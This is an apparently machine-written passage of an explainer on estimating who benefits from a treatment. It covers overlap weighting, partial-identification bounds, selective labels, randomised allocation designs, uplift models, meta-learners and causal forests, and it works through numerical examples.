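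But the result then applies only to women. The method of Crump and colleagues dropped 2,363 of 2,675 records from a well-known dataset on a job-training programme. They acknowledge that they chose the remaining people for the sake of precision, not because they were interested in that group. D'Amour and colleagues show that such losses are hard to avoid when treatment is predictable. The share of people left after trimming can't exceed the error rate of the best classifier of treatment, divided by the cut-off. If that classifier is 97% accurate and the cut-off is 0.1, at most 30% of people remain.

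Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off. A treated person gets the weight 1 − e(X) and an untreated person gets e(X), so people with characteristics X count in proportion to e(X)(1 − e(X)). People with a propensity of 99% count about a twenty-fifth as much as people with a propensity of 50%. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these weights give the smallest variance in large samples. If the propensities come from an ordinary logistic regression, the weighted treated and untreated groups also have exactly the same average for every recorded characteristic. In the student data, overlap weights raised the effective sample size from 510 to 650.

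Lu and colleagues argue that evidence is most useful for patients who could plausibly receive either treatment. This focus is reasonable for a guideline writer who wants to settle a disagreement between doctors, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to keep treating group A. Trimming and overlap weighting would both give A and C no weight, so the estimate would be B's benefit of 2 points.

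Truncation keeps everyone but caps the weights, for example by treating a propensity of 0.999 as 0.95. The capped patients then no longer represent everyone they should, although truncation appears to preserve the original question. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) simulated the common practice of choosing the cut-off that gives the narrowest confidence interval. As overlap got worse, the intervals stayed narrow but moved away from the true effect. In some newer versions of trimming and truncation, the bias disappears as the sample grows. According to *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), these versions work only for chance violations, not structural ones.

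### Bounds for group A

An analyst can also keep the original question and report the full range of answers consistent with the records. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in 1990, and *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) gives the derivation. The average outcome under an option combines the recorded outcomes of people who received it with the unknown outcomes that everyone else would have had under it. Replacing the unknown outcomes with their lowest and highest possible values gives the lower and upper bounds on the average.

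Everyone in group A received the drug and 5% died. Their untreated risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the reduction in risk from treatment lies between −5 and 95 percentage points. Group C went untreated and 40% died, so the reduction in risk from treating them lies between −60 and 40 points. These bounds exist only because a risk can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) notes that the effect on an outcome without limits could be any number.

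These ranges are too wide to be conclusive, but modest assumptions can narrow them. Suppose that the drug doesn't raise the average risk in any group, and that patients in A would have been at least as likely to die without it as patients in B, whose untreated risk is 10%. Then treatment must reduce A's risk by at least 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points.

| Assumptions | Benefit in A | Benefit in B | Benefit in C |
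|---|---|---|---|
| None about A or C | −5 to 95 | 2 | −60 to 40 |
| The drug doesn't raise average risk | 0 to 95 | 2 | 0 to 40 |
| A's untreated risk is also at least B's | 5 to 95 | 2 | 0 to 40 |

A hospital with 2,000 courses of the drug can now make most of its decision. A gains more than B, so A must be one of the two groups that benefit most. The records don't show whether the other 1,000 courses should go to B or C, but that choice matters much less. Treating A and B leads to 530 deaths and treating A and C leads to 540, compared with 670 when the hospital ranks patients by observed risk. Either choice prevents at least 130 deaths, even though the assumption is too weak to determine A's true benefit of 15 points. With only 1,000 courses, the hospital has to choose between A and C, and the bounds don't determine which group benefits more.

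The assumption about A and B resembles one economists use to study wages. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper assumed that people with higher test scores would earn at least as much on average as people with lower scores, given the same schooling. They learned little from this assumption alone, but they got fairly tight bounds when they also assumed that more schooling never lowers wages and that people who choose more schooling have at least as much earning potential as people who choose less.

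The assumption is plausible for A if doctors always treated these patients because they seemed to be in more danger than B. But they left C untreated despite a 40% risk of death, so danger evidently wasn't their only reason for treating. Perhaps they treated A because the drug works well for such patients, in which case A's untreated risk could be lower than B's.

Ma and colleagues narrow the bounds differently, by limiting how quickly risk can change between similar patients. Suppose doctors treat everyone aged 80, and 12% of them die. At age 70, where treatment varies, the untreated risk is 20%. If untreated risk changes by at most L percentage points per year of age, it is at least 20 − 10L at age 80, so treatment helps if L is below 0.8. The analyst can compare that figure with how fast untreated risk changes at younger ages. If it never changes by more than 0.5 points a year at those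 ages, the benefit at 80 is probably at least 3 points. This estimate can still be wrong if untreated risk changes abruptly at the age when doctors start treating everyone.

### Outside evidence and existing practice

A trial from somewhere else can supply the missing outcome. Xu and colleagues, for example, took the effect of statins from trials. If a trial in patients like those in A found that the drug cuts the risk of death by three-quarters, A's untreated risk would be estimated as 5% ÷ 0.25 = 20%, which is correct. If the trial had enrolled patients like those in B, the estimate for A would be 6.25%, which is too low. Expert judgement can also supply the missing outcome, as in the redrawn asthma term, but nobody can then check that judgement against the records.

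A hospital may also decide to leave its settled practices alone. Zivich and colleagues point out that evaluating a rule requires positivity only for the options the rule assigns. The hospital can't estimate what would happen if it stopped treating A, but it can evaluate any rule that keeps treating A, keeps not treating C and changes only the treatment of B. Treating all of B would take 2,000 courses and lead to 50 + 80 + 400 = 530 deaths, while treating none of B would take 1,000 courses and lead to 550. These happen to be the fewest deaths possible with each number of courses.

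That result depends on the doctors being right about A and C. If the drug did nothing for A, the hospital would keep using 1,000 courses on A, and no one could tell from its records that they were wasted.

### Selective labels

In some settings, the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome that matters. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants with similar records, and 80 of those released, or 10%, miss their court date. If the judge had released all 1,000, the rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of the 200 in jail would have missed theirs.

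A model trained on released defendants will apply their 10% figure to jailed defendants too. This is wrong if judges jailed people for reasons that don't appear in the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. When judges jail everyone of a certain kind, positivity also fails, and the model has to extrapolate from other kinds of defendants.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem using data on 758,027 New York City arrests. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. This finding avoids the problem because it uses only observed outcomes. When the model's decisions replaced the judges' in a simulation, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed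 dates.

The simulation had to assign outcomes to defendants whom the model would release but judges had jailed. To test its conclusions without assigning outcomes, the researchers relied on cases reaching lenient and strict judges more or less at random. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to jail the riskiest of them until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Everyone left free in this test had actually been released, so no outcomes were missing. The model still did better than the stricter judges. This method can't evaluate releasing people whom even the lenient judges would jail.

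### Randomising close decisions

An organisation can stop creating gaps in its records by making some decisions at random. In a tie-breaker design, people with clearly high scores get help, people with clearly low scores don't, and a lottery decides for those near the cut-off. The organisation gives up little by doing this, because it was nearly indifferent about whether to help the people in the lottery. But the result applies only to people near the cut-off, so the effect on the clearest cases remains unknown.

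Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, instead give everyone some chance of either outcome and adjust the chances to need. Their method chooses the probability of treatment p(X) to minimise

E[1 ÷ p(X) + 1 ÷ (1 − p(X))],

while keeping within the budget and giving enough of the help to people with high scores. The expression measures how imprecise the estimated average effect will be. It equals 4 when everyone has an even chance. If half the people have an 80% chance and half have a 20% chance, it is 6.25, so a study needs roughly 56% more participants for the same precision. With chances of 95% and 5%, it needs about five times as many. Moderate priority for people in need is therefore cheap, but near-certainty is expensive.

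Wilder and Welle tested the method on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. The method could often achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with less than twice as many participants as a standard randomised trial. The risk scores came from real data, but the researchers simulated the treatment effects.

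Many services keep waiting lists, so they can't hold a lottery each time a place opens. In *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to housing support by randomising which priority queue a person joins. People with higher risk scores have a better chance of joining the top queue. Staff then offer housing as usual, serving higher queues first and, within each queue, the people who have waited longest.

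Queue assignment is random, but who gets housing also depends on when people apply. More people may apply in a bad winter, when homelessness is harder to escape and places are scarce. Directly comparing housed and unhoused people could therefore mix the effect of the winter with the effect of housing. Lee and colleagues compare the queues instead. Suppose that, among people with the same risk score, 90% of those in the top queue get housing and 20% become homeless, compared with 10% and 28% in the lower queue. Being in the top queue raised the housing rate by 80 percentage points and lowered homelessness by 8, so housing reduced homelessness by 8 ÷ 80, or 10 percentage points, among people whose housing depended on their queue. This assumes that the queue affects homelessness only by changing whether people get housing, not how long they wait for it.

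The researchers tested the design on the records of 2,317 people from a large US county's housing programme, with enough places for half of them. They simulated who would become homeless, assuming that housing had the same effect on everyone. The design kept most of the priority for high-risk people and was only modestly less precise than a fully random allocation. The comparison between queues remained unbiased when application times were related to need, while the direct comparison could be badly biased. The researchers don't report a field trial, so it is still unclear how applicants and staff would respond to the lottery.

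### When is it acceptable to withhold a standard treatment?

None of these designs justifies withholding an effective treatment just to complete a dataset. Lu and colleagues describe uncertainty about which treatment is better as a prerequisite for taking part in a randomised trial. An individual doctor may still have a firm opinion. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that the relevant uncertainty is honest disagreement among experts as a whole.

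The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. It allows a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and going without the best proven treatment doesn't add to participants' risk of serious or irreversible harm.

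Doctors can routinely use a treatment that hasn't been shown to work. Some had given corticosteroids to patients with head injuries for decades before the CRASH trial randomly assigned 10,008 such patients to corticosteroids or a placebo. In the results published in 2004, 21.1% of patients on corticosteroids had died within two weeks, compared with 17.9% on placebo, so withholding the drugs was safer than giving them.

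Scarcity also changes the ethical question. If a county has housing for only half the people who qualify, the other half will go without whether or not anyone runs a study, and a lottery changes who they are. Wilder and Welle accept that officials may still have good reason not to deny help to people at high risk, so their method lets officials set how much priority those people keep.

The case for a trial in group A is weak. If the hospital withheld the drug from a random 500 of these patients, 75 more would die. The hospital wouldn't know that number in advance, but anyone who accepts that A's untreated risk is at least B's should expect at least 25 extra deaths. Also, if the hospital has 2,000 courses, it would give A the drug whatever the trial found.

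When the hospital has only 1,000 courses and must choose between A and C, it can learn more safely from C. No one in C has ever received the drug, so if the hospital had courses to spare, a trial there would offer it to some patients without withholding a standard treatment from anyone. With 2,000 patients in each arm, enrolled over several years, the trial would usually estimate the benefit to within about three points. The true benefit in C is one point, so the trial would probably show that C gains less than 5 points, the minimum gain in A.

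## How do uplift models and meta-learners estimate who benefits?

If the records include every confounder and people of each kind received each option, the adjustment formula reduces to a subtraction:

τ(X) = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X), with μₐ(X) = E[Y | A = a, X].

Here τ(X) is the CATE, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with characteristics X. An analyst can read both averages from a table if X is only an age group. But when X consists of thirty test results, hardly any two patients match, so the analyst has to estimate each average from similar patients. Several methods can do this, and they can give very different estimates from the same records.

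### Four kinds of customer

Marketers met the problem early because they ran so many experiments. Firms measured each campaign by comparing contacted customers with a random control group, but then chose whom to contact next with models that ignored the control group. In *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (2011), Radcliffe and Surry say they became interested in fixing this in about 1996. Others worked on it independently, and nearly everyone used a different name: differential response (Radcliffe and Surry, 1999), incremental value (Hansotia and Rukstales, 2001), true lift (Lo, 2002) and net lift (Larsen, 2010).

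A blog post, Scientific Marketer's *The Fundamental Campaign Segmentation* (2007), divides customers into four types. Persuadables buy only if the firm contacts them. Sure things buy either way, and lost causes never buy. Sleeping dogs buy only if the firm leaves them alone. Suppose a firm has two groups of customers with different mixtures of these types:

| | Persuadables | Sure things | Lost causes | Sleeping dogs | Buy if contacted | Buy if left alone |
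|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal customers | 2% | 48% | 44% | 6% | 50% | 54% |
| New customers | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0% | 15% | 5% |

The usual tool, which marketers call a response model, is trained only on contacted customers. It predicts who buys after contact, so it can't distinguish persuadables from sure things, and it ranks the loyal customers first. But contacting 1,000 loyal customers loses 40 sales, while contacting 1,000 new ones gains 100. A model of who buys without contact also fails, because it can't distinguish sure things from sleeping dogs.

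An uplift model uses the control group as well, and estimates

uplift(X) = P(buy | X, contacted) − P(buy | X, not contacted).

The difference between the two rates equals the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. As with the four types of defendant described earlier, we can't tell from the two rates how many people of each type there are, so an uplift model can only find groups in which contact raises or lowers sales.

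The blog post gives a plausible account of sleeping dogs in campaigns to stop customers from leaving. Some unhappy customers stay with a phone company only because cancelling is a nuisance, and a call about renewal gives them an easy chance to leave. The post's writer worked for a firm that sold uplift software, which is a reason for some caution about its claim of overwhelming evidence. *Who Let the Dogs Out*, an analysis of a fashion brand's data, found hardly any sleeping dogs and argues that ignoring the category can improve a campaign.

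Estimating uplift also takes far more data than estimating purchase rates. Radcliffe and Surry describe a typical campaign as raising the purchase rate from 1% to 1.1%. Their rule of thumb is that the uplift multiplied by the size of each group should be at least 500. That campaign would need 500,000 contacted customers and 500,000 controls.

### The S-learner

In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) use the term meta-learner for a procedure that breaks effect estimation into ordinary prediction problems. The analyst can solve each problem with any standard method, such as linear regression, a random forest or a neural network.

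We can compare the methods using 2,000 hypothetical patients and a drug that lowers the risk of death by five percentage points at every age. Doctors gave the drug to a random tenth of the patients.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| 60 and over | 100 | 25 (25%) | 900 | 270 (30%) |

With one characteristic, subtraction gives the right answer. Real analyses involve many characteristics and need software to choose how much detail the data can support, and the errors come from those choices.

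The S-learner, named for its single model, has two steps:

1. Fit one model, μ̂(X, A), to everyone's outcomes, with treatment as an ordinary input.
2. Predict each person's outcome with treatment switched on and off, and subtract: τ̂(X) = μ̂(X, 1) − μ̂(X, 0).

Lo's method is a version of this that uses a regression with extra terms combining treatment with each characteristic. Without those terms, a linear regression would estimate the same effect for everyone.

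Most prediction software also uses regularisation, which keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit noise. The lasso, for example, minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the absolute size of each coefficient. Suppose the analyst applies the penalty only to the treatment coefficient. If the unpenalised estimate of the effect is d and n is the number of patients, the lasso moves d towards zero by

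λ ÷ [2n × e(1 − e)],

and stops if it reaches zero. With 2,000 patients and a propensity e of 0.1, the divisor is 360. A penalty of 9 turns the true effect of −5 points into −2.5, and a penalty of 18 or more turns it into zero. If doctors had treated half the patients, a penalty of 9 would have moved the estimate by only 0.9 points. The pull towards zero is therefore strongest when one of the groups is small.

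A decision tree can miss the treatment effect because it splits patients on whichever variable most reduces its squared error. Splitting these patients by age reduces the total squared error by 20, while splitting them by treatment reduces it by 0.45. A tree that makes only a few splits may never separate treated patients from untreated ones, and then its estimated effect is exactly zero.

This bias is useful when the treatment does nothing for most people. In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, the S-learner did well when the true effect was zero for many people. It is less suited to finding rare benefits, because it tends to erase small real effects.

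### The T-learner

The T-learner uses two models, and marketers know it as the two-model approach:

1. Fit μ̂₁(X) to the treated people only, and μ̂₀(X) to the untreated people only.
2. Subtract: τ̂(X) = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X).

Treatment can't drop out of this calculation, but the two models may smooth the data differently. In the example, only 30 treated patients died, so software that guards against overfitting might leave out age and predict the overall risk, 15%, for every treated patient. With 360 deaths among the untreated, the other model can use age, and it correctly predicts 10% for patients under 60 and 30% for the rest. The T-learner then estimates effects of 15 − 10 = +5 points for the younger group and 15 − 30 = −15 points for the older group. The drug appears to increase deaths among younger patients and to help older ones three times as much as it does. Each model may suit its own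 data, but the difference between them mostly reflects how much each one was smoothed.

Regularisation causes a similar problem in linear models. Nie and Wager (2017) point out in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that fitting two separate lassos pulls each model's coefficients towards zero but can push the difference between them away from zero. The problem is worst when the treated and control groups differ in size.

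In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) simulates 1,000 people and a treatment that has no effect on any of them. The outcome follows a jagged curve, and the chance of treatment is 10% on one side of the covariate's range and 90% on the other. Because each group is scarce on one side, the curves fitted separately to treated and untreated people are too smooth or too rough in different places. Subtracting one curve from the other produces an elaborate pattern of effects, even though the true effect is zero everywhere.

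The T-learner can also miss the variable that determines uplift. Radcliffe and Surry simulated 64,000 customers with two characteristics, x and y. Spending depended heavily on x, while uplift depended only on y, rising from about 3 to 8. They fitted one decision tree to the contacted customers and another to the controls. Both trees split only on x, which explained most of the variation in spending, so the difference between their predictions did not depend on y. A tree built to find differences in uplift split first on y, and its estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.3. Two linear regressions did much better than the two ordinary trees when each included both variables, because the effects of x then largely cancelled.

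The T-learner did especially well in Künzel and colleagues' simulations when treated and untreated outcomes followed complicated patterns with nothing in common. *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) also concludes that separate models do better when the effect is as complex as the outcomes.

With enough data, the choice of meta-learner may hardly matter. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed a Michigan experiment in which 38,218 registered voters received a letter that threatened to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, and 191,243 did not. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. The S-learner's and T-learner's estimates had a correlation of 0.99, partly because the data included only seven characteristics of each voter. When the researchers simulated smaller experiments from the same data, the T-learner did worst.

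### The transformed outcome

A different approach is to build a single number for each person whose average equals the effect, and then predict that number:

1. Estimate the propensity e(X), or look it up if the data come from a trial.
2. Replace each outcome with Y* = Y × (A − e(X)) ÷ [e(X)(1 − e(X))].
3. Regress Y* on X.

Y* is Y ÷ e(X) for a treated person and −Y ÷ (1 − e(X)) for an untreated one. These are the inverse-propensity weights described earlier, so the average of Y* at a given X is μ₁(X) − μ₀(X). In the example, each death counts as 10 among treated patients and −1.11 among untreated ones. Among the 1,000 patients under 60, 5 treated and 90 untreated patients died, so Y* totals 5 × 10 − 90 × 1.11 ≈ −50. The average is −0.05 per patient, or −5 percentage points.

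The method doesn't use an outcome model, so it avoids the errors that come from smoothing one badly. It fails if the propensity is wrong, and it can be extremely noisy even when the propensity is right. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, for example, there might be 1,000 patients, half of them treated, whose pressures average about 140 with a standard deviation of 20. Y* is around +280 for a treated patient and −280 for an untreated one, though the drug may change pressure by only 10. The average of Y* has a standard error of about 9, compared with 1.3 for the difference between the two groups' average pressures. Künzel and colleagues found that the method performed poorly in their simulations and didn't pursue it.

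Statisticians call a number like Y* a pseudo-outcome. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) warns against confusing it with a potential outcome. Pseudo-outcomes are meaningful only when averaged over many similar people. A value of 10 for a patient who died, for example, doesn't describe anything that could happen to that patient.

### The X-learner

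Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for data with many more people in one group than in the other. It starts with the T-learner's two models and then uses each to fill in the outcome that the other group is missing:

1. Fit μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ separately, as in the T-learner.
2. For each treated person, compute D₁ = Y − μ̂₀(X). For each untreated person, compute D₀ = μ̂₁(X) − Y.
3. Regress D₁ on X among treated people to get τ̂₁(X), and D₀ on X among untreated people to get τ̂₀(X).
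4. Combine them: τ̂(X) = g(X) × τ̂₀(X) + (1 − g(X)) × τ̂₁(X), usually with the estimated propensity as g(X).

In the example, the model for untreated patients is good and the model for treated patients is bad. Subtracting the good model's predictions from the treated patients' outcomes gives τ̂₁ = 5 − 10 = −5 points for the younger group and 25 − 30 = −5 for the older one. Subtracting the untreated patients' outcomes from the bad model's predictions gives +5 and −15, the same wrong estimates as the T-learner's. Since only a tenth of patients were treated, these bad estimates get a weight of 0.1. The final estimates are −4 and −6, close to the true effects.

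The second regression also lets the analyst choose a simple model for the effect, however complicated the outcomes are. Künzel and colleagues prove that when the effect is linear and there are enough untreated people, the X-learner's squared error falls in proportion to 1 ÷ n, where n is the number treated. They conjecture a more general version. No learner was always best in their simulations, but the X-learner was never the worst. They recommend it unless the analyst strongly believes the effect is mostly zero.

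The X-learner still depends on at least one good outcome model. If μ̂₀ is five points too high for some type of patient, D₁ is five points too low for every treated patient of that type, and the second regression can't correct the error. Choosing the weights well helps only when the better model belongs to the larger group.

### The R-learner

The R-learner first removes whatever the characteristics alone can predict. Let m(X) = E[Y | X] be the average outcome under past practice, which is the observed risk when the outcome is death. Since a share e(X) of people received the treatment, m(X) = μ₀(X) + e(X)τ(X). A person's actual outcome is μ₀(X) + Aτ(X) plus noise. Subtracting one from the other gives

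Y − m(X) = (A − e(X)) × τ(X) + noise.

So the part of the outcome that X doesn't predict is proportional to the part of treatment that X doesn't predict, and the effect is the ratio between them. Nie and Wager turn this into an algorithm:

1. Fit m̂(X) and ê(X) with whatever methods predict best, always predicting for people whom the model didn't train on.
2. Choose the function τ̂ that minimises the average of [(Y − m̂(X)) − (A − ê(X)) × τ(X)]², plus a penalty for complexity.

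An ordinary risk model is therefore appropriate here as a first step. The penalty in the second step applies only to the effect, so it favours simple effects without simplifying the outcome model.

Nie and Wager tested this on an experiment with phone calls that urged people to vote. The original researchers had found no effect. People's chances of getting a call varied with their state and how competitive the election was. A naive comparison suggested that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points, while a proper analysis showed that any effect was under 1 point. Nie and Wager then changed some of the recorded outcomes to create a known effect. For example, a call now lowered turnout by 25 points among 50-year-olds who had voted in 2000. They trained each method on data from 100,000 people.

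| Method | Typical error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| R-learner, flexible first step and lasso for the effect | 2.2 points |
| One lasso for outcome and effect together | 2.5 points |
| R-learner, flexible in both steps | 3.5 points |
| BART, a flexible tree-based model for everything | 6.4 points |

The best combination used flexible models for outcomes and propensities and a simple model for the effect. It did best partly because the artificial effect chosen for the comparison was also fairly simple.

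The weak point of the R-learner is the propensity. If ê is right, errors in m̂ cancel on average. If only m̂ is right, the estimate shrinks by a factor of

e(1 − e) ÷ [e(1 − e) + (e − ê)²].

In the drug example, estimating the propensity as 20% instead of 10% changes −5 points to −4.5, and an estimate of 40% changes −5 to −2.5. The squared error in the second step also weights people by about e(1 − e), like the overlap weights described earlier, so the model fits least closely for people whom doctors almost always or almost never treated.

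### The DR-learner, and the same patients worked through

The "DR" stands for doubly robust. The DR-learner starts from the T-learner's estimate and corrects it using the outcome models' errors, weighted by the inverse of the propensity. In Kennedy's version, the analyst splits the data into three parts:

1. Estimate the propensity ê(X) on the first part, and the outcome models μ̂₁(X) and μ̂₀(X) on the second.
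2. For each person in the third part, compute the pseudo-outcome

 φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + (A − ê(X)) ÷ [ê(X)(1 − ê(X))] × (Y − μ̂_A(X)),

 where μ̂_A(X) is the prediction for the option that the person received.
3. Regress φ on X. If data are scarce, rotate the three parts and average the results.

This example returns to the patients under 60 and ignores the splitting to keep the numbers simple. The flawed outcome models predict a 15% risk with the drug and 10% without it, so the T-learner's estimate is +5 points. The propensity is 10%. For a treated patient who died, φ = 0.05 + (1 − 0.15) ÷ 0.1 = 8.55.

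| Patients under 60 | Number | φ for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, died | 5 | 8.55 | 42.75 |
| Treated, survived | 95 | −1.45 | −137.75 |
| Untreated, died | 90 | −0.95 | −85.5 |
| Untreated, survived | 810 | 0.161 | 130.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | −50 |

The average is −0.05, or −5 points, the true effect. The model for treated patients had overestimated their risk by 10 points, and the correction subtracted those 10 points. The same calculation for older patients changes the estimate from −15 to −5 points.

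A little algebra shows why this works. For people with characteristics X, the average of φ differs from the true effect by

(e − ê) × [(μ₁ − μ̂₁) ÷ ê + (μ₀ − μ̂₀) ÷ (1 − ê)].

The error is a product. It is zero if the propensity is right, whatever the outcome models predict, and it is also zero if both outcome models are right, whatever the propensity. So if either part approaches the truth as the data grow, the DR-learner does too, provided that the final regression can represent the effect. When both parts are slightly wrong, the product is usually smaller than either error. If they're both badly wrong, the correction can do damage:

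| Method | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −5 | −5 |
| T-learner with the flawed outcome model | +5 | −15 |
| DR-learner, flawed outcome model, correct propensity (10%) | −5 | −5 |
| DR-learner, correct outcome models, propensity estimated as 20% | −5 | −5 |
| DR-learner, flawed outcome model, propensity estimated as 20% | 0 | −10 |
| DR-learner, flawed outcome model, propensity estimated as 5% | −15 | +5 |

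In the last row, the DR-learner is as far off as the T-learner, but in the opposite direction for each age group. It estimates triple the drug's true benefit for younger patients and makes the drug look harmful to older ones. Underestimating a small propensity makes the weights too large, so the correction overshoots. Even correct weights become unstable when propensities are close to zero, as with any inverse-propensity weighting.

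Kennedy proves that, apart from constant factors, the DR-learner's squared error is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error of an ideal estimator fitted to both potential outcomes for each person. The second is the product of the propensity model's squared error and the outcome models' squared errors. In simulations with the jagged curve and 2,000 people, the DR-learner was much more accurate than the T-learner, with the X-learner in between. It also came closest to the ideal estimator in a harder test with 500 characteristics, though all the methods made larger errors there. The true effect was zero in both tests, which favors methods like the DR-learner that can fit a simple effect even when the outcomes are complicated.

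### Causal trees and forests

Some methods build the effect into the prediction algorithm itself. An ordinary decision tree divides people into small groups, called leaves, and predicts each leaf's average outcome. A causal tree instead estimates the effect in each leaf L as

τ̂(L) = average outcome of treated people in L − average outcome of untreated people in L.

The tree should make splits that separate people with different effects, not people with different outcomes. Simply choosing the split with the biggest difference in effects doesn't work well, because tiny groups show extreme differences by chance. Radcliffe and Surry choose the split whose difference is most statistically significant. If U_L and U_R are the estimated effects on the left and right of a split, their criterion is close to

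(U_R − U_L)² ÷ (1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + 1/N₃ + 1/N₄),

where the Ns count the treated and untreated people on each side. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 customers, half of them contacted. A split into equal halves whose effects differ by 6 points scores 2.25. A split that isolates 25 contacted customers and 25 controls, with a difference of 20 points, scores only 0.5.

A tree that searches hundreds of possible splits will still exaggerate the differences it finds. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, therefore require trees to be honest, for example by using one set of people to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects in the leaves. The cost is that each step has fewer people. Their causal forest works as follows:

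1. Draw a random subsample of the data, and grow an honest causal tree on it.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Average the trees' estimates of τ(X) for each person.

Wager and Athey prove that causal forest estimates approach the true effect as the data grow, and that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples. These intervals help analysts judge whether a patient's expected benefit exceeds the cost of treatment. The proof assumes that the records include all confounders, that overlap holds and that average outcomes change smoothly with X. In their simulations, causal forests had less bias and variance than nearest-neighbour matching, especially when there were many characteristics.

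This simple version compares treated and untreated people within a leaf. If a leaf mixes sicker and healthier patients and doctors treated the sicker ones more often, the comparison is confounded, even when the records include how sick each patient was. A later version by Athey, Tibshirani and Wager reduces this problem by using the same subtraction as the R-learner. Künzel and colleagues found that causal forests performed about as well as meta-learners built on random forests, but that meta-learners built on other models could do significantly better.

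### Recent benchmarks and pre-trained models

Researchers can't score these methods on ordinary records because they don't know anyone's true effect. Most benchmarks therefore combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. The usual score is the average of (τ̂(X) − τ(X))², or its square root, where τ̂(X) is the estimated effect for people with characteristics X and τ(X) is the true effect.

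Since 2025, several teams have also tested neural networks that are pre-trained to estimate effects. The developers train the network on many artificial datasets whose effects are known. An analyst can then give it a new dataset and get estimates without further training. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced CausalFM, which performed competitively with other methods on every benchmark its developers tried. Other such models include CausalPFN and Do-PFN. Alternatively, an analyst can use TabPFN, which is pre-trained to predict ordinary outcomes from tables of data, inside a meta-learner.

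*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (September 2026) tested both approaches on three benchmarks with simulated outcomes (ACIC 2016 and two versions of the LaLonde job-training data). It also tested them on three real trials, using outcomes measured before the treatment began, so the true effect was zero for everyone.

| Data | Best meta-learner with TabPFN-v3.5 inside | Best method overall |
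|---|---|---|
| ACIC 2016 | X-learner | A TabPFN-based method |
| LaLonde-PSID | DR-learner | CFRNet, an older neural network |
| LaLonde-CPS | DR-learner | CausalPFN |
| ACTG 175 (true effect zero) | S-learner | A TabPFN-based method |
| Pennsylvania (true effect zero) | S-learner | A TabPFN-based method |
| Illinois (true effect zero) | S-learner | CausalFM |

The S-learner's three wins should count for little when choosing a method to find who benefits, because a test with a true effect of zero favours a method biased towards zero. The other rows show that the choice of meta-learner still matters when the base model stays the same.

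The paper's figures for CausalPFN also show how large the errors can be, and where they come from:

| Data | Mean squared error | Part due to a wrong average effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIC 2016 | 3.24 | 0.11 | 3.13 |
| LaLonde-CPS | 11.2 million | 7.55 million | 3.65 million |
| LaLonde-PSID | 44.0 million | 27.2 million | 16.7 million |

The LaLonde outcome is earnings, so the last row means a typical error of about $6,600 per person, and the results varied greatly between runs. Much of the error on both LaLonde datasets came from getting the average effect wrong. An organisation with a fixed number of places can tolerate this error, because adding the same amount to everyone's estimate doesn't change their order, but it matters a great deal when an organisation is deciding whether the programme is worth its cost.

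*Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (November 2026) compared pre-trained causal models, general table models and traditional estimators on IHDP, ACIC 2016 and the two LaLonde datasets. The paper's own new method, MoE-Learner, performed best overall. Traditional estimators were sometimes the best on one dataset but less consistent. For example, inverse-propensity weighting did very well on the LaLonde data, but it estimates only the average effect and can't show who benefits.

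These rankings also depend on how much each method is tuned. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) tried a range of settings for the models inside its five meta-learners, but ran causal forests and three neural networks with their default settings. A gap between the two sets of methods could partly reflect the extra tuning. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) uses earlier simulation studies to choose the X-learner and R-learner as strong methods to compare against. Those are reasonable starting points, but no method has been best across all these datasets.

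### Unmeasured confounding

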